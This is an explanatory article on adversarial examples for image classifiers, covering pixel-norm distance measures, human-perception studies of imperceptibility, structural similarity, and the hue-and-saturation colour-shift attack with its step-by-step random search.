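# Adversarial images made by recolouring, rotating and warping: how the distance measure affects what people notice and what models get wrong

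## What counts as an adversarial example, and what does the distance measure decide?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although people still see what was there before. The input is usually a photograph, and the model is usually an image classifier, a program that names the object in a picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that a leading network of the time labelled correctly and changed the pixel values by amounts a viewer can hardly see. The network then labelled a random selection of the altered photographs "ostrich".

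Most later research kept to that pattern, letting the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. Other research drops the limit on pixels and studies attacks that shift the colours of a whole picture, repaint single objects, rotate or slide the image, or bend it locally. These changes are large when measured pixel by pixel, but their inventors have often described them as imperceptible. Whether that description is justified depends on what "imperceptible" means and whether anyone tested it with people.

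### From picture to label

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel takes one number for brightness if the picture is grey, or three for red, green and blue if it is in colour, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses a scale on which each number runs from 0 (off) to 1 (full). The classifier is a function that turns this list into a probability for each possible class. The probabilities add up to 1, and the classifier's label is the class with the highest probability.

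Write $F(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to image $x$, $c$ for the correct class, and $x'$ for the altered image. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, state the standard definition as three conditions that must hold together:

$$F(x) = c, \qquad F(x') \neq c, \qquad D(x, x') \le \varepsilon.$$

An adversarial example is an altered image that the classifier gets wrong, even though it classified the original correctly and the two images are close. A distortion metric $D$ measures how close they are by assigning a number to their difference, and the budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest distortion the attacker may use.

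Requiring a correct answer at the start stops attackers from taking credit for the model's own mistakes. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who can pick the easiest wrong label needs no change on a fifth of the images. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) close a related loophole in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing altered images on people, by leaving out pictures with more than one defensible label. Otherwise an attacker could change the model's answer from "keyboard" to "mouse" on a photograph of a desk that holds both, and count that as a success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "ostrich".

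The closeness condition is the contested one. In the opinion piece *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) proposes replacing it with the requirement that the true label stays the same. This would allow rotation, blur and any other visible change that preserves the label. However, someone would have to establish that the label is preserved, whereas a program can quickly compute $D(x, x')$ for many images. Researchers call an example an *unrestricted adversarial example* if no pixel-based limit applies to the change. For these examples, Fazlija and colleagues replace the distance measure with a statistical test on human ratings.

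### The pixel norms

Nearly all the literature takes $D$ from one family, the Lp norms, which this field applies to raw pixel values:

$$\|x - x'\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - x'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The three Lp distances that matter are L2, L∞ and L0. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. L∞, the limit as $p$ grows, is the largest change to any single value. L0 is the number of values that changed, and is written in the same notation although the formula is undefined at $p = 0$.

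Take a strip of three grey pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and alter it in two ways:

| Altered strip | Change per pixel | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0, +0.3, −0.4 | 2 | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | +0.3, +0.3, −0.3 | 3 | √(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09) ≈ 0.52 | 0.3 |

The strip ending in 0.5 is closer to the original by L0 and L2, but the strip ending in 0.6 is closer by L∞. Of the two, an L∞ budget of 0.35 allows only the strip ending in 0.6, and an L0 budget of 2 allows only the strip ending in 0.5. The choice of metric therefore determines which images an attacker may submit, regardless of the classifier.

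Differences in units often cause confusion. Some papers count brightness from 0 to 255, so a budget of "8" means 8/255, or about 0.03 on the scale above. Papers also measure L0 differently for colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three colour values changed, while others count each changed value separately.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain how a budget as small as 0.03 can fool a model. They use a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker moves every value by $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every move then increases the sum, and with $n$ values and an average weight size of $m$, the total increase is $\varepsilon m n$. For a 32-by-32 colour image and a budget of 8/255, that is about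 96 times the average weight size, although no single value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like one for the same thing to happen.

An early experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, showed that whether a change to an image fools a network depends more on the direction of the change than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues made a small network misclassify every training image with an average distortion of only 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on the 0-to-1 scale). Random noise nearly twice as large caused no errors in the same network.

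### Two jobs for a metric inside an attack

An attack program can treat the metric as a fence. It then looks for the most damaging image inside the budget, where damage means the *loss*, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct class. With $\delta$ for the change, $y$ for the correct label and $\theta$ for the model's internal parameters, the task is

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

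The program may use the whole budget even when a smaller change would flip the label. The result for each image is whether the label flipped at this $\varepsilon$.

Alternatively, the program can minimise the distance itself. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change $r$ with the smallest L2 length that gives the image a chosen wrong label. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the length and the loss for the wrong label, and varied the weight to find the smallest change they could that produced that label. This gives a distance for each image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, points out that this form makes it easy to replace L2 with another measure of similarity. Several attacks replace it with a measure based on perceived colour.

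Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search inside a fence. The gradient of the loss tells, for each pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, moves every value one small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, and, if the image has strayed outside the budget, pulls it back to the nearest permitted one (the "projection"). Then it does the same again:

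$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ the pulling back. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated version the benchmark. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at different points with very similar losses. This suggests that further restarts would gain little, though it does not prove that no worse image exists. The finding concerns small L∞ changes and does not carry over to every kind of alteration.

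Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals, and an attack with that access is called a *white-box* attack. A *black-box* attacker can at most submit images and read the model's answers. Such an attacker can still build images that fool a substitute model and hope that they also fool the *victim model*, the one under attack. This is called *transfer*. Szegedy and colleagues saw it even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct ones, sometimes much weaker. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack kept 45.8% accuracy under direct white-box attack, 64.2% on images made against an independently trained copy of itself, and 86.0% on images made against a copy trained in the ordinary way.

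### Adversarial training, and how to read a score

*Adversarial training* is the defence that produced that network. During training, the program attacks the model as it currently stands, trains on the resulting images with their correct labels, then attacks the updated model, and so on. Mądry and colleagues write this as a contest between a minimum and a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

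The inner part is the attack, and the outer part adjusts the model so that even the worst permitted change does little harm on average. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. That figure overstates the method's success, because they attacked with the same single-step procedure they had trained on. Mądry and colleagues later found that single-step training with large budgets gave no resistance to the repeated attack. Their own version holds up better, but it covers only the changes in $S$. Training a model against an L∞ budget of 8/255, for example, gives no assurance that it will still recognise a red car recoloured blue.

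Papers report the outcome of an attack in two ways. *Attack success rate* is the share of images the model classified correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards. *Robust accuracy* is the share of all test images that the model still gets right under the strongest attack anyone tried. The two usually don't add up to 100%, because they are shares of different sets of images. The network above, tested on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), scored 87.3% on untouched images and 45.8% under attack. Its error under attack was therefore 54.2%, but it had already misclassified 12.7% of the images before the attack. If the attack corrected none of those errors by accident, its success rate was (87.3 − 45.8) / 87.3, or about 47.5%.

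Robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. On this same network and budget, 56.1% of images were still classified correctly after a single-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a stronger attack can lower. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

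### Four things people mean by "imperceptible"

The budget is a stand-in for human eyesight, and its users know that it is a rough one. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe it as a convention that rests on a one-way fact: images that are close enough in a pixel norm look alike, but images that look alike need not be close. Sharif and colleagues found in studies with people that even the budgets in common use can let through images that look different. They also observe that "similar" is itself ambiguous. So is "imperceptible", which papers apply to at least four properties:

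- *Indistinguishable from the original.* A viewer who has both images side by side cannot tell them apart.
- *Not recognised as edited.* A viewer who sees only the altered image does not suspect that anyone changed it.
- *Natural-looking.* The picture shows a scene that could plausibly exist, with believable colours and shapes.
- *Same label.* People still name the same object.

Gilmer and colleagues make similar distinctions from the attacker's perspective, between changes that nobody could detect, changes that merely preserve the content, and inputs that arouse no suspicion. They add that whether viewers detect a difference depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for one.

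An image can look natural even when people know it has been edited, as a portrait with a fashionable filter often does. ImageNet, the large collection of photographs used in much of this research, also includes old, badly lit and low-resolution pictures that look strange without any editing. Fazlija and colleagues therefore compare altered images with the collection they came from rather than with a standard of photographic realism.

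Two invented cases show that an image can have some of the four properties without the others. In the first, an attacker neatly recolours the bodywork of a red car blue in a photograph of a street and changes nothing else. In the second, an attacker rotates a photograph of a dog on a lawn by 10 degrees, and the software fills the empty corners with black, as it did in the main experiments of Engstrom and colleagues.

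| | Red car turned blue | Dog photograph tilted by 10° |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable side by side | No | No |
| Not recognised as edited when seen alone | Yes | No: the black corners show it |
| Natural-looking | Yes | Yes for the scene, no for the frame |
| Same label from people | Yes | Yes |

Cropping away the black corners could make the tilted picture pass for a careless snapshot, so the answer for a rotation depends on the border as much as on the angle. Both pictures far exceed the usual pixel budget. Changing the paint's RGB values from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), for example, would give an L∞ distance of 0.7, about 22 times the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues allowed. Engstrom and colleagues write that a small rotation looks "visually similar" to the original, but their attacks turn images by up to 30 degrees, so they cannot mean that nobody could tell the two apart.

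How much an altered image can differ from its original depends on the attack. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where the two had to be indistinguishable, and in 2018 they could not find a convincing one. They give the contrasting example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and alters the video to get past an automatic copyright check. Viewers can see the odd borders or strange crop, but they don't mind as long as they can follow the fight.

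## Do pixel norms match what people see?

A pixel budget can shut out images that look like the original and let in others that look different, and Sharif and colleagues put these two errors in the language of logic. Staying within the budget is *necessary* for similarity if every similar-looking image does so, and *sufficient* if every image that does so looks similar:

$$\text{necessary: } \; \text{similar} \Rightarrow D(x,x') \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{sufficient: } \; D(x,x') \le \varepsilon \Rightarrow \text{similar}.$$

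They argue that closeness under the usual pixel norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike to people. If it isn't necessary, a defender who trains only on images within a set pixel distance of the original has no protection against similar-looking images beyond that distance. If it isn't sufficient, adversarial training can do harm, because the model learns the original label even for images in which people see something else.

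### Large distances between similar pictures

Sharif and colleagues use two 32-by-32 photographs to show that images can look alike to people without a small norm between them. Engstrom and colleagues had rotated and shifted the photographs slightly, and a classifier then mistook the dog in one for a cat and the horse in the other for a truck. In both cases at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a maximum of 55.43, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. By comparison, changing every value by 8/255, a common limit, gives an L2 distance of only 1.74.

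The distances are so large because a pixel norm compares each pixel with the one at the same position in the altered image. In a 32-by-32 picture of vertical stripes, alternately black and white and one pixel wide, a sideways shift of one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 3,072 colour values change by 1, so L0, L2 and L∞ all reach their maximum, yet a viewer sees the same stripes.

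If the stripes are eight pixels wide, the same slide changes only the four columns next to an edge (assuming the pattern continues past the border). L0 falls to 384 and L2 to about 19.6, but L∞ is still 1. If the picture is a smooth ramp from black on the left to white on the right, each value changes by about 0.03, which is roughly the common budget. The same movement therefore produces different distances depending on how sharp the picture's edges are. Most photographs have plenty of edges, and Gilmer and colleagues note that for most images a one-pixel shift would be subtle to a person but large in any Lp norm.

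Sharif and colleagues did not ask anyone whether the dog and the horse looked unchanged, and a viewer who saw both versions side by side could probably notice the tilt. The one-pixel shift is a better example of a change people may miss.

### Small distances between different pictures

The researchers did use human participants to test sufficiency, meaning whether images that are close under a pixel norm also look alike to people. They ran three online studies, one per norm, with 399 participants in all. They thought asking people directly how similar two images are would be unreliable, because images can be similar in many ways, so they showed originals and altered versions to separate groups and asked each person to label 25 images from a list of ten categories. If the groups disagree about what a picture shows, the two versions cannot look alike.

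One group saw the originals. A second saw images altered to fool a classifier while staying recognisable. A third saw images altered by a similar amount, but in a way meant to mislead people as well. The classifiers were the attack-resistant networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The percentages give the share of labels that were correct:

| Norm and images | Size of change | Originals | Altered to fool the model | Altered to mislead people too |
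|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, digits | 4.9% of pixels (model), 4.5% (people), on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result is clearest for the digits. A member of the team edited 75 of them by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible and checking the network's answer along the way. The edits changed about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, enough to close a loop or erase a stroke. For every edited digit, the label that most participants chose was wrong. Participants read a different digit and were confident in their answers, rating their confidence at 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.47 in the most confident group.

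The photographs are weaker evidence. Average confidence fell to about 3 in the groups that saw the misleading versions, so many participants were probably guessing at an unclear picture. The budgets were also large. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 distance of 6 themselves because they had found no published upper limit, and it is more than three times what a change of 8/255 to every value produces. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used the L∞ budget of 0.1, but it is also about three times 8/255. Neither study shows that people mislabel photographs altered by 8/255. Sharif and colleagues allow that a smaller budget might prevent images that mislead people, though it might also rule out many of the images that fool only the model. They also stress that published attacks aren't necessarily visible just because their budget permits misleading images, since an attack program may never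 produce the worst images it is allowed.

Images a small Lp distance apart can show different things, and other researchers have confirmed that this harms defences, at least for digits. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that changes which digit an MNIST image shows without changing the model's answer. Against models defended with Lp budgets, it could reduce true accuracy to that of random guessing. Training had made these models insensitive to small changes, including those that turn one digit into another.

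### Structural similarity as a replacement

In the L2 and L∞ studies, the recognisable and the misleading photographs lay equally far from their originals. Sharif and colleagues had made them differ by raising or lowering another measure, *structural similarity* (SSIM), which its designers built to gauge the quality that an image loses in compression. It compares two images through small windows, and multiplies one term for brightness, one for contrast and one for pattern:

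$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{2\mu\mu' + C_1}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma\sigma'+C_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xx'}+C_3}{\sigma\sigma'+C_3}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the mean brightness in the two windows, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ the standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance, which is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. The constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ keep the fractions stable when the other quantities are near zero. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

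SSIM separated the recognisable photographs from the misleading ones, but like a pixel norm, it compares images position by position. Sliding the one-pixel stripes by one pixel keeps their brightness and contrast almost the same but swaps light and dark, so the last term, and therefore the score, is about −1. On real pictures, Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly turned copy. Photographs of two different animals scored 0.89, while one of those photographs scored only 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face in it. A high SSIM, like a small pixel norm, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike to people.

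Combining distance measures doesn't necessarily help. If an image must pass two tests, it fails whenever either one wrongly rejects it, as one might reject a rotated horse. If it only has to pass one of them, a single wrong acceptance, such as accepting a swapped face, is enough to let it through.

### Where people first notice a change

People usually notice a change well before it makes them name a different object, so labelling studies detect only large mismatches between pixel norms and perception. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) instead measured the *just-noticeable difference*, the smallest change that an observer reports seeing.

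The experiment used three photographs from ImageNet that often appear in this research, a panda, a macaw and a cat, at 299 by 299 pixels. A participant saw one of them and pressed an arrow key to strengthen an alteration step by step, then submitted the picture once it looked just noticeably different. Participants could return to the original. Each photograph had ten kinds of alteration, called directions. Two came from standard gradient attacks, and the other eight were simple patterns, such as a rectangle in the middle or randomly scattered dots. Four more trials tested attention with a picture that suddenly turned noisy at step 20, and anyone who stopped more than two steps from that point was excluded. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 42 remained.

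The simple patterns allow a test of every pixel norm at once. Each pattern changes a fixed number $s$ of colour values, all by the same amount $a$ on the 0-to-255 scale, raising dark values and lowering bright ones. The distance from the original is then

$$\|x-x'\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{s} a^p\Big)^{1/p} = a\, s^{1/p}.$$

Suppose people notice a change once its distance under some norm passes a threshold. Whatever the norm and threshold, two patterns with the same $s$ share the factor $s^{1/p}$, so they must become noticeable at the same strength $a$.

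Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in an image of a cat, either scattered or around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at a strength of 62 and the changes around the eyes at 37. If both patterns were equally easy to see, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. People look at the eyes, but a pixel norm gives a change there the same weight as an equal change in the background, so no value of $p$ can account for the gap.

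Colour also affects what people notice. When 288 colour values in the panda picture were changed, people noticed at a median strength of 57.5 if these were the red values of 288 pixels, but at 31 if they were all three values of 96 pixels. Altering more of a picture can also make the change harder to see. People noticed a change to a square covering about a ninth of the panda picture at a strength of 6, but noticed the same change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white fur.

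### How far off each measure is

In a later version of the work, Sen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, put a number on the mismatch. If a measure matched perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be equally far from the original. So they took the largest of these distances and divided it by the smallest. A perfect measure would give 1. Using the median participant and leaving out those who gave up without seeing any change, they found:

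| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Deep features (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

*Earth mover's distance* treats each image as a histogram of pixel values and measures how much of one histogram has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. The *deep features* are the 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, a standard image classifier. They were a poor match for what people see. On the macaw, the just-noticeable version with scattered red dots was 1.8 from the original in these features, while the version from a gradient attack was 13.6 away, as expected, because the attack had searched for changes that disturb this same network. Sen and colleagues did not test LPIPS, a learned distance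 also built on a network's features.

The five-digit ratios need some caution because two of the ten directions changed only a single red value out of 268,203. About half the participants never saw that change, even at full strength. Any measure that sums or averages over the whole picture gives such an image a distance near zero from the original, and dividing by that distance produces an enormous ratio. The top of the ranking is more informative. L3 came closest for the macaw and the cat, and L∞ for the panda. The 2019 paper, which compared the spread of the distances instead of the extremes, also ranked L3 first.

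Two results on the cat suggest why a $p$ near 3 does comparatively well. A small rectangle of 288 values became noticeable at a strength of 35, and a large square of 30,603 values at 12, so the larger patch needed less change. A norm that matched perception would give both images the same distance. L∞ does not depend on patch size, so it gives 35 and 12, which differ by a factor of 2.9. L2 gives size too much weight, and its distances of about 594 and 2,099 differ by a factor of 3.5 in the other direction. The L3 distances are about 231 and 375, a factor of only 1.6 apart. An attacker could limit the L3 distance, since *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a search method that works for any $p$ above 1. But L3 was still off by a factor of 11 to 18 across all ten directions, and like every other pixel norm, it does not account for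 whether a change falls on the cat's eyes.

The later paper also shows both kinds of error at the common L∞ budget of 8 out of 255. Inception V3 changed its answer to "lynx" once the small rectangle on the cat reached a strength of 20, but the typical participant did not notice the rectangle until 35. A rectangle at strength 25 therefore fools the model unnoticed at about three times the budget. This finding is based on people's responses, which were not collected for the turned horse. On the panda, the typical participant noticed a single-step gradient attack at a strength of 4, half the budget. Lowering the budget to exclude the visible changes to the panda would exclude even more of the unnoticed changes to the cat, while raising it to include those would allow plainly visible changes to the panda.

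A few counterexamples are enough to refute a general rule, and these experiments supply them, but they provide much less evidence about how visible any particular attack is. The three photographs all show animals, and viewers could look back at the original whenever they liked, which someone inspecting uploaded pictures usually can't do. Participants were also told that the images would not be rotated or cropped. None of the ten directions recoloured an object or shifted the hue of the scene, and the one that altered the whole picture mostly reduced its contrast.

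### Why researchers keep using them

Many researchers have used pixel norms without arguing for them. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception, and the rest gave no justification. But there is a serious case for pixel norms that doesn't depend on their matching human eyesight.

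Researchers still use pixel norms partly because they are fast to compute, and an attack may measure the distance thousands of times during one search. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) uses human judgement instead. A program generates a small batch of candidate images, a person picks the ones that look closest to the original, and the program generates the next batch from those. This works, often after only about ten rounds of questions. Different people make similar choices, which can differ from a ranking by L1 (the sum of all the changes). But a person has to answer the questions for every image, and evaluating a defence takes hundreds or thousands of images.

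Pixel norms also make robustness claims precise enough to test. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the Lp setting "highly limited" and accept that it doesn't match real threats. They defend it because a claim such as "this model resists L2 changes up to 1.5" can be refuted by one misclassified image within that budget, and anyone can calculate the size of the change. Testing the claim "this model resists imperceptible changes" would require a panel of viewers and agreement about what to ask them. With a small budget, an evaluator can also give every image near a labelled photograph the same label without asking anyone to look, as Gilmer and colleagues describe.

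Carlini and colleagues add that a model which fails under small Lp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. The reasoning is about sets. If a realistic attacker may make any change that preserves the content, then the permitted images include the tiny pixel changes along with much else, and enlarging a set can't make its worst member less bad:

$$S_{\text{small}} \subseteq S_{\text{real}} \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{x' \in S_{\text{small}}} L(x') \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S_{\text{real}}} L(x').$$

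This argument holds only if the budget is small enough that every image within it keeps its content, so Sharif's edited digits count against large budgets but not very small ones. It also assumes that the attacker can change individual pixels, which is possible when uploading a file but not when sticking tape on a road sign. Within those limits the argument seems right, because a network that calls a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after an invisible change has made a mistake, even if the test that found it was artificial.

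An image can be far from the original in pixel distance and still be readable as the same digit. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They changed only the background, leaving the strokes of each digit and a thin margin around them alone. The digits stayed readable, but the classifier got none of them right. In a cruder attack, they drew a line at a random angle across the digit, and half the time they needed six attempts or fewer to fool the classifier. Raising the limit above 0.3 would not fix this, because any limit large enough to include the altered backgrounds would also include images of other digits.

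Gilmer and colleagues concluded that defences against small pixel changes have little to do with security. An attacker who needs any mistake can feed in ordinary photographs until the model gets one wrong, and many defences make that easier by lowering accuracy on untouched images. One co-author, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed in a separate passage. He argued that it matters for security whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and that a single gradient step finds them reliably in most undefended models. The group agreed that errors found this way are worth removing, and recommended studying them as a contribution to machine learning in general.

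Later authors disagree about the value of small Lp budgets. Borji thinks they have steered researchers towards the wrong kinds of model, and that errors under visible changes matter as much as errors under invisible ones. He proposes plotting accuracy against the size of a change, as psychologists do for human observers, because a score at one small budget shows only the start of that curve. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, gives a reason to keep studying Lp changes. Resistance to them is a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and the problems replacing it are harder to define, which makes progress harder to measure.

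Pixel norms are still in common use. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks image classifiers separately under L0, L1, L2 and L∞. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order was the same at all three levels of testing, so the scores are reproducible. But on CIFAR-10, a different model ranks first under each of the four norms.

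## How does shifting hue and saturation fool a classifier?

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) describes an attack that can completely change a photograph's colours while keeping every outline in place. It needs only two numbers per image, one for how far to turn all the colours around the colour wheel and one for how much to strengthen or fade them. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), a paper on a later recolouring method, credits Hosseini and Poovendran with the first attack of this kind. The HSV colour-shift attack is named after the colour space it works in, though other papers call it SemAdv, SAE or SemanticAdv.

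### Hue, saturation and value

Computer-graphics researchers designed HSV in the 1970s so that people could pick a colour without working out how much red, green and blue it contains. *Hue* is the position on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120°, blue at 240° and red again at 360°. *Saturation* is colourfulness, from 0 for grey to 1 for the strongest colour. *Value* is the largest of the three RGB numbers. Write $m$ for the smallest of the three, with all of them on the 0-to-1 scale. The conversion, as OpenCV's *Color conversions* sets it out in the manual of a widely used image-processing library, is then

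$$V = \max(R,G,B), \qquad S = \frac{V-m}{V}, \qquad H = \begin{cases} 60\,(G-B)/(V-m) & \text{if } V=R\\ 120 + 60\,(B-R)/(V-m) & \text{if } V=G\\ 240 + 60\,(R-G)/(V-m) & \text{if } V=B \end{cases}$$

with 360 added to a negative hue, and a saturation of 0 for black. The hue of a grey pixel is undefined, because $V - m$ is zero, and software usually records it as 0°.

An orange pixel with RGB components (200, 100, 50) out of 255 has a value of 200/255, or 0.784. Its saturation is (200 − 50)/200 = 0.75, and its hue is 60 × (100 − 50)/(200 − 50) = 20°.

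Converting back gives $V$ as the largest number, $V(1-S)$ as the smallest and $V(1-S(1-t))$ as the middle one, where $t$ is the distance from the hue to the nearest of red, green and blue, divided by 60°. For the orange pixel, $t$ is one third. Turning its hue by 120° gives 140°, which is 20° past green, just as the original was 20° past red. The pixel therefore has the same three numbers in a different order and becomes (50, 200, 100), a green. Red changes most, dropping by 150 out of 255, so the L∞ change is 0.59, about 19 times the common limit of 8/255.

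### Why value is not brightness

Hosseini and Poovendran describe value as the brightness of a pixel, and they take brightness to carry the structure of the object. Value is a poor measure of brightness as people see it, though, because the eye is much more sensitive to green light than to blue. *Relative luminance*, which web designers use to check whether text stands out from its background, takes account of this. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives it as

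$$L = 0.2126\,R_{\text{lin}} + 0.7152\,G_{\text{lin}} + 0.0722\,B_{\text{lin}}.$$

The subscript marks a correction for the way image files store light. Each number $c$ on the 0-to-1 scale becomes $((c+0.055)/1.055)^{2.4}$, apart from very dark values, which follow a simpler rule. For the orange pixel the corrected numbers are 0.578, 0.127 and 0.032, and the luminance is 0.22. Hue shifts leave its value and saturation alone but change its luminance a great deal:

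| Hue shift | RGB | Hue | Value | Relative luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 100, 50 (orange) | 20° | 0.784 | 0.22 |
| 120° | 50, 200, 100 (green) | 140° | 0.784 | 0.43 |
| 240° | 100, 50, 200 (violet) | 260° | 0.784 | 0.09 |

A hue shift can even swap light and dark. For example, an orange shape on the violet background from the last row is lighter than its surroundings, at 0.22 against 0.09. After a shift of 240°, the shape is violet and the background is green, so the shape is much darker. Hosseini and Poovendran point out that people find photographic negatives harder to recognise than colour-shifted images, but a hue shift can also partly reverse light and dark, as a negative does.

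HSV is also not *perceptually uniform*: equal steps in its values don't always look equally large. A nearly black pixel of (20, 10, 5) has the same hue and saturation as the orange pixel. Shifting its hue by 120° gives (5, 20, 10), which is still nearly black, although the same shift turns orange into green. A pure hue shift doesn't change grey pixels at all, so it has no effect on a black-and-white photograph. The size of a hue shift is therefore a bad guide to how visible it will be.

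### The search, line by line

The aim that Hosseini and Poovendran set themselves contains no distance metric. They write $\Omega$ for the human visual system and look for an image $x^*$ with

$$\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \quad \text{and} \quad F(x^*) \neq F(x),$$

so that people see the same object and the classifier gives a different label. No program can compute $\Omega$, so they require instead that the value of every pixel stays the same. That condition alone isn't enough, because changing the hue and saturation of each pixel at random would satisfy it and cover the picture with coloured noise. They therefore shift every pixel by the same two amounts, $\delta_H$ and $\delta_S$, and prefer a small change in saturation:

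$$\min |\delta_S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} x^*_H = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1\\ x^*_S = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1)\\ x^*_V = x_V\\ F(x^*) \neq F(x). \end{cases}$$

Hue runs from 0 to 1 in this notation, so 1 is a full turn of the wheel, and "mod 1" carries a hue that passes the end back to the beginning. Saturation has ends, so "clip" sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The program looks for a solution by trial and error:

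1. Convert the image to HSV and set the trial counter $i$ to 0.
2. Draw a hue shift at random from the whole wheel.
3. Draw a saturation shift at random between $-i/N$ and $i/N$, where $N$ is the maximum number of trials, set to 1,000 in the experiments.
4. Apply both shifts to every pixel, leaving value alone, and give the result to the classifier.
5. If the label differs from the label of the original, return this image and stop. Otherwise raise $i$ by 1 and go back to step 2. After $N$ failures, return nothing.

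This is a black-box attack because the program uses no gradients and needs only the classifier's label for each attempt. The program chooses just two numbers, the shifts in hue and saturation, so 1,000 random guesses cover the possible combinations quite densely. Random guessing would be hopeless if it had to choose 3,072 colour values.

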